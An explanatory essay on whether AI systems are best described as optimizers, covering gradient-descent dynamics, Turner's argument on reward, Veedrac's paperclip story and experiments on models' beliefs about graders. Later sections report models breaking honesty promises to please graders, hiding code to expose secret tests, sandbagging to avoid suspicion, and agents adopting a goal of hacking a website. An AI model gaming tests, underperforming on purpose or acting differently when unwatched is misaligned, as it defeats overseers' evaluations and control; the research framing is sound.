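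Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, describes a valley in which a ball and gradient descent end up in very different places. The valley floor slopes gently toward a region where the walls get steeper. A ball in syrup would keep moving along the floor indefinitely, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.3 stops where the curvature across the valley is about 6.7, which is 2/0.3. Berthier derives this limit on curvature for valleys whose walls are much steeper than their floors. The derivation is a formal argument, not a rigorous proof, and the prediction fails in some artificial examples.

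*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) attributes the effect to sampling a continuous process at intervals, which can also make a wheel on film seem to turn backward. In *The Map Behind the Flow*, Hofmann (2026) gives an example where the sampling interval changes the answer. The loss (x² − 1)²/4 has two valleys, with minima at −1 and 1. A ball in syrup that starts at 1.8 stops at 1. Gradient descent from the same point with steps of 0.5 jumps over the ridge to −0.216 and then settles at −1. With steps of 1.1, just over the threshold for these valleys, it can end up alternating indefinitely between about 0.81 and 1.12. Whether that is a fault depends on how precise an answer the user needs. Hofmann concludes that the step size helps determine which solution gradient descent reaches.

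The written loss is therefore a good but incomplete guide to what training does. The limit on sharpness can arise without anyone intending it. A programmer who chooses a shorter step just to be careful also raises the limit.

### Goals that come from staying alive

*A Matter of Time* argues that living systems differ from both the ball and the program. Its definition of goal-directedness excludes systems that merely relax to equilibrium, such as the ball, and systems whose goals come from outside, such as a thermostat. A cell's most basic goal comes from its own organization. Its membrane and enzymes are always breaking down, and the cell must keep replacing them to remain able to do so. Whatever keeps this process going counts as success for the cell, whether or not anyone observes it.

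A system can persist without maintaining itself. A candle flame lasts as long as it has fuel, but it doesn't make or repair the wick that holds it in place. One test for self-maintenance is to damage a part and check whether the system restores it. For example, a cell can repair a hole in its membrane, but a thermostat can't replace a broken sensor.

*A Matter of Time* draws on the philosopher Mark Bickhard's account of failure, which doesn't require a designer. Bickhard held that each of an organism's actions presupposes conditions under which the action would help keep the organism alive. If a bacterium swims toward a chemical that resembles sugar but that it can't digest, the presupposition is false and the bacterium has made an error. A program that diverges makes no such error, because its numbers can grow without limit without harming the program.

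Under the theory, a nonliving synthetic system could have goals if it produced and maintained its own organization, although current AI systems don't. The term "agency" applies only to systems that choose how to act by internally anticipating possible futures, so polymer bubbles that grow and multiply in the laboratory are not expected to count as agents.

This is a good explanation of how something can go wrong for a system itself. It works less well as a general account of what organisms aim at. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upriver to breed and then die, because natural selection favors behavior that leaves more offspring, even if it kills the parent. The theory also doesn't determine when describing a system as an optimizer helps to predict its behavior. We can predict the results of Stockfish's games very well by assuming that it aims to win, although it does nothing to maintain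 itself.

### Kind or degree

The ball and plain gradient descent differ partly in degree, because shortening the algorithm's steps brings their paths arbitrarily close together. But no single scale covers all the differences between such systems. Unlike plain gradient descent, a bacterium compares outcomes and maintains itself, but its objective is harder to replace.

A training run can change a policy because of results that arrive many steps later, and this is the best candidate for a difference in kind between a learning algorithm and a rolling ball. A heavier ball or a steeper valley would still not make the ball respond to a pit beyond the next ridge. That would require something that registers the result and uses it to change the next attempt, though the parts that do this can be very simple. Suppose a device returns the ball to the start after each run, tilts the track a little at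 random, and keeps the new tilt only if the ball stops closer to a chosen mark. The ball still only rolls downhill, but the ball, the track and the device together form a crude learning algorithm.

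## What the optimizer description predicts about AI systems

When a device tilts a track at random and keeps the tilts that bring a ball closer to a mark, nobody concludes that the ball wants to reach the mark. But people often reason this way about AI systems. A training algorithm keeps changes that improve a network's score, the finished network scores well, and it seems natural to say that the network is trying to score well. This combines three claims:

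- Training optimizes a loss or a reward.
- The trained model does well by that measure.
- The trained model pursues that measure, so it will keep working toward it in new situations.

If a network is too small for its task, the first claim can be true while the second is false. The second can also be true without the third. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to look for coins. The paper also mentions a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognize the hospital that took them.

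Someone who accepts only the second claim can predict that the agent will do well on levels like those it trained on. To predict what it will do after someone moves the coin, they need the third claim or some other account of what the agent learned.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward probably won't be the main goal of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The third claim is especially tempting for such agents because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. An example is a cleaning robot that would rather press its own reward button than pick up trash.

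Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, so the robot is more likely to use them again in similar situations. Those computations were probably about the trash, such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". Training strengthens plans to obtain reward only if the robot was already acting on them. When the robot later works out what the button does, its training has given it no particular reason to press the button. A robot that steers toward clean rooms may even have a reason not to, because it could foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash alone.

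Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward doesn't mean training will produce agents that want reward. He compares this to natural selection, which favored organisms that passed on their genes but didn't produce organisms whose goal is to pass them on. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as the color of the doors in the earlier maze example.

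A short calculation makes the argument more precise. Suppose a model follows some habit with probability p, and its average reward is r₁ when it follows the habit and r₀ when it doesn't. In the simplest version of policy-gradient training, the kind of reinforcement learning that Turner's essay addresses, each step changes the log odds of the habit by an amount proportional to

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

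If a robot that aims at reward and one that aims at clean rooms pick up the same trash, they get the same reward (r₁ = r₀), and training favors neither aim. If a robot never acts on thoughts about reward, p is zero, and training can't strengthen those thoughts, however much reward acting on them would bring.

Either condition may fail for language models. A language model has learned about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so p may not be zero. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that starting from such a model would change the analysis in ways the essay hadn't considered. The two rewards can also differ. If a program can pass a coding task's tests without working properly, a model that thinks about the tests may get more reward than one that thinks only about the program.

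The choice of algorithm matters too. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a commenter called gwern argued that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner discusses value iteration, one of the methods that theorems guarantee will find the best possible policy. It estimates how much reward each situation leads to, and repeatedly updates each estimate using those for neighboring situations. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the agent would eventually go there because of these estimates, even if it had never tried the drug. Turner replies that the theorems don't apply to real agents, which can't safely try every action. This seems right about the theorems, but it leaves open how much agents will come to care about reward when nothing guarantees that they will.

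### A dangerous answer from a model without goals

A model with no goals of its own could still give dangerous answers. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) argues this through a story about a very capable text predictor. The predictor has no wants and no memory between answers, and it can't think about anything for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds.

A predictor is imitating a helpful assistant, and a user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. It suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it answers with a short program that would query the predictor for a list of ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code. The predictor needn't want paperclips to write this program. It only has to recognize that such a program would be a good answer and that the assistant it is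 imitating would know how to write one.

Veedrac then imagines the user running the program. It might crash, or it might place a dozen orders for paperclips. But one of its many copies might also detect that the copies are poorly coordinated, write code to organize them and shut down the rest. The resulting system would ruthlessly pursue paperclips, although the predictor inside it would still have no goal. Veedrac compares strong optimization to a tiger, with agents as only the teeth it uses.

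The first half of the story is stronger than the second. In the terms used earlier, the predictor is a solver, and one of the solutions it finds is a steerer. The second half shows that a disaster is conceivable, but most of the steps leading to it are assumptions. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also objected to the idea that agency and optimization power are independent, considering it clearly false on any reasonable definition of either term.

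The predictor's lack of a goal still matters in the story. In what Veedrac calls the true ending, the user reads the program and decides not to run it, and the predictor does nothing to change the user's mind. An agent that wanted paperclips might have disguised the program or argued for it. This protection disappears if software runs a model's code automatically, as happens in many systems built to act on their own.

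### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the process that scores a model's answers. A model that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves identically to one that optimizes for what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

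They began with points of programming style that have no right answer. To build a list in the language Python, for example, a programmer can write an ordinary loop or a more compact expression called a comprehension. The experiment works as follows:

1. Generate thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts about a world where the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. Generate a matching set about a world where the preferences are the other way around.
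3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

If each copy uses the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model's behavior depends more on the grader's preferences than on the users'. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, so they contain no AI behavior for a model to copy. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize that it was being tested. When they did state them there, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a trap and wrote the code the user wanted.

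The two preferences have to conflict because models infer one from the other. In an early experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favored comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to follow the law and started using comprehensions. When the preferences conflicted, the method correctly identified whom each of three models had been trained to please, at least on short programming tasks.

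The researchers then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could complete a programming task by breaking that promise. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

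| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Reversing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the earlier version and multiplied them by about 68 for the later one. The later version also followed the grader more on programming style, on average across 14 sets of tasks. When the documents described conflicts among users, the leadership and European law, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the later version was simply better at absorbing the content of any document.

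Learning that the grader rewards completing the task didn't make the later version dishonest, because it had broken its promise at about the same rate as the 87 percent before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, even though the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted it to complete the task. A developer who saw only how it behaved after reading those documents might have wrongly concluded that it cared about honesty.

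Højmark and colleagues call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer also requires that the model would choose reward over the task itself, so these results don't show that o3 is one. In another example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model had information that a grader would reward even ones, and it disregarded the request. This comes closer to Turner's definition, but the researchers picked the example for illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Their method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

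vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 findings with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The training did not have the same effect on Olmo 3. A single attempt on a different model doesn't refute the o3 findings, but it is evidence against assuming that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking.

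What a model learns from reward probably matters. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had been trained in reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in tests to get a high score. Reversing the documents shifted the original model's behavior toward the grader by an average of 33 percentage points and the reward-hacking version's by 86.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

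People have mostly argued about such effects in words rather than mathematics. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework called trait selection decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during training, much as the Price equation does for traits in a population. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to reach the more specific hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

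The earlier formula for habits helps explain why. Suppose a model trains equally often in N environments. Each environment has a local habit that works only there and starts with a probability of 10 percent. Thinking about the grader works in every environment but starts with a probability of only 0.1 percent. Assume both kinds of habit improve the reward equally when used. Each local habit can grow in only one step out of N, so its initial growth is proportional to 0.1 × 0.9/N. Thinking about the grader can grow at every step, so its initial growth is proportional to 0.001 × 0.999. The local habits initially grow faster if there are fewer than about 90 environments, and thinking about the grader grows faster if there are more.

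If thinking about the grader started out ten times rarer, it would need about 900 environments to grow faster than the local habits. On a logarithmic plot of starting frequency against number of environments, the boundary where the two grow equally fast is a straight line. *Physics of RL* also reports an approximately straight boundary, but its model follows training to the end, whereas this calculation covers only the first steps.

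The same reasoning applies to any general strategy. A commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic also works across many environments and isn't reward-seeking, and another agreed that the same is true of most reasoning skills developers want. Varied training could therefore strengthen careful reasoning as well as attention to graders. Researchers could find out which it strengthens more by training copies of one model on different numbers of environments and repeating the document experiment on each.

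### What an objective helps people anticipate

Højmark and colleagues list several consequences of the short hypothesis that a model seeks its grader's approval, which a list of the model's past answers wouldn't reveal. Such a model could do very well on safety tests, because those have graders too, and then behave differently where it expects no grader. If developers penalized bad behavior, the model might learn only which behavior graders check for. More varied training examples might not help either, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will earn full marks on all of them.

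Some recent incidents fit this description. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI models, found GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. An observer would have known to look for something like this by supposing that the model was working toward a high score, but not by supposing that it was writing the program its user had asked for.

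But the observer has to choose the right objective. In another case they cite, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without authorization and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An observer who assumed that the model wanted the highest possible score would have made the wrong prediction. Scoring well without raising suspicion fits better as the objective, but it is easier to identify after the fact. An observer who keeps revising the objective to fit each new case ends up with the trivial explanations described earlier.

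A model's written reasoning about graders also doesn't reliably show how much the grader affects its behavior. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but their behavior in the promise test depended on the grader to very different degrees. A model can also respond to a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from ones that were harder. Suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the representation helped produce the behavior, which a mention of the grader alone can't establish.

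### Consistent choices and inconsistent errors

A model that optimizes a single objective should make consistent choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested this by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then looking for numbers, one for each outcome, that would predict the choices. This is a version of the economists' test that Kim failed by buying inconsistent baskets of fruit. Such numbers predicted the choices of larger models better, which the paper took as evidence that models develop coherent values as they get larger.

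Their result rules out purely random answers, but it is weaker evidence that the model has a goal. A model that has to pick one of two outcomes can't answer that it has no preference. If it picked A over B 51 percent of the time, B over C 51 percent of the time and A over C 52 percent of the time, an observer could still rank all three, even though the model would be close to indifferent. Consistent answers also don't establish that the model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. A novelist could answer hundreds of questions consistently as a character without sharing the character's wishes.

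*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is the same every time the model repeats a task, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer to a question is 20. One model always answers 23, and another answers 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first model's error is all bias because its average answer is 3 too high, while the second model's error is all variance because its average answer is right. Only the first model's errors look like those of a system consistently optimizing the wrong objective.

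*The Hot Mess of AI* reports that the longer the models it tested spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. It also describes transformers trained to imitate an optimizer step by step, which should be a favorable case for the optimizer description. As these transformers grew larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right direction before they learned to follow it reliably.

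This evidence suggests that powerful AI systems may fail in some way other than competently pursuing the wrong goal. But a system can still have a goal when variance accounts for a large share of its errors. As a model improves, its systematic mistakes may disappear first, leaving a few errors that are mostly random. A model could also pursue different goals on different attempts, and its errors would then count as variance even if it pursued each goal competently.

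Another way to test for a goal is to give a model one and measure how fully it uses its abilities to pursue it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt and colleagues (2025), measures a model's abilities on parts of a task, then calculates how well it would do on the whole task if it used them fully. For example, a model that measures blocks correctly 90 percent of the time and stacks them correctly 90 percent of the time should do both correctly about 81 percent of the time, if the errors are independent. If it succeeds only 60 percent of the time, inability to measure or stack doesn't explain the difference.

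Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested fell short in this way, and that prompting them to try harder had only a moderate effect. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may well do better. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the comparison with measured ability might avoid counting a stone that can't move as a failed seeker of cheese. It could also prevent the opposite mistake of assuming that a model will use all its abilities to pursue its goal. That assumption would lead people to overestimate both how useful a model is and how dangerous it is.

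### Goals that come from other agents

A model's goal may also depend on other systems around it. *Math for AI safety* describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them this goal. Their behavior would be hard to describe without mentioning a goal, but someone who had studied one of these agents alone could easily have failed to predict which goal it would adopt.

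Cheating could spread between agents in a similar way. Suppose an agent that never cheats on its own starts cheating after it sees a teammate cheat and get away with it. A defender of the optimizer description could reply that the agent had been optimizing for a high score all along and learned from its teammate that cheating would get it one.

An experimenter could test this reply by having the grader reject the teammate's cheat. An agent that optimized only for its score should then be much more cautious about cheating, unless it had mainly learned that cheating was possible and tried a better cheat. If it copied the rejected cheat anyway, imitation would seem the simpler explanation.

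Either way, tests of the agent working alone would have been misleading. An observer who saw only those tests might have concluded that the agent had a stable objective that included following the rules, and would have predicted its behavior well until it joined a team.

### A predictor that plays characters

The main alternative is to describe a language model as a predictor that plays characters. According to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a model first learns to write like many different people and mixtures of them. Further training then narrows this range to the character of an assistant. The narrowing is uneven and may constrain the assistant's helpfulness more tightly than its honesty.

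On this description, an observer should ask what a certain kind of writer would produce next in a certain kind of text. This explains why a small change to a prompt can replace a patient tutor with a ruthless villain without changing any objective stored in the network. Veedrac's story relies on the same idea. Its predictor writes the program partly because the prompt presents the text as a conversation with a smart, helpful language model, which would plausibly be able to query itself.

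The predictor description also offers an explanation for how bad behavior spreads. Højmark and colleagues cite studies in which training a model to exploit its tests made it misbehave in unrelated situations. This would be surprising if training taught only a particular trick, but less so if it shifted the model toward a character who cheats, because such a character would probably be untrustworthy in other ways too. Researchers have reduced the spread with training prompts that permit the exploit, which fits this explanation because a character who does what the instructions allow isn't being dishonest. But the prompts don't prevent the spread entirely, and the optimizer description offers another explanation, in which the model learns to treat approval as separate from doing the task.

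The predictor description can become as trivial as the utility function that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does. If a model does something unexpected, an observer can always say it was playing a character who would do that. To make a testable claim, the observer has to name the character beforehand and say what would bring it out or replace it.

The description also fits less well as reinforcement learning changes a model. Predicting text doesn't by itself explain why the later version of o3 depended more on its beliefs about the grader than the earlier one. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* itself holds that the assistant's character can drift substantially during reinforcement learning. Rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning helps achieve them, and for many goals this includes reasoning that favors acquiring resources and avoiding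 shutdown. A character can also be an optimizer. A model that convincingly plays a chess champion has to choose strong moves, and the best way to predict the game's result may be to assume that it wants to win.

The two descriptions are therefore compatible, and how well each works depends on the system. Stockfish plays every game to win, so a single goal is enough to predict its results, and there are no characters to consider. For language models, a single goal is often too simple. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property that a model has on a specified range of inputs, and limit their claims to the situations they tested. They suggest, for example, that a model might rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users in ordinary conversation, but reason about graders when a task resembles its training.

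The description "pleases users in conversation and graders in programming tasks" is longer than a single goal but still far shorter than a list of the model's responses. It can also be tested. If researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader, its code should change and its conversation should stay much the same. If its conversation changed just as much, a single goal of pleasing the grader would be the better description. If its code changed only when the prompt described a programmer who cares about scores, a description of the character the model plays would predict more than either of these.
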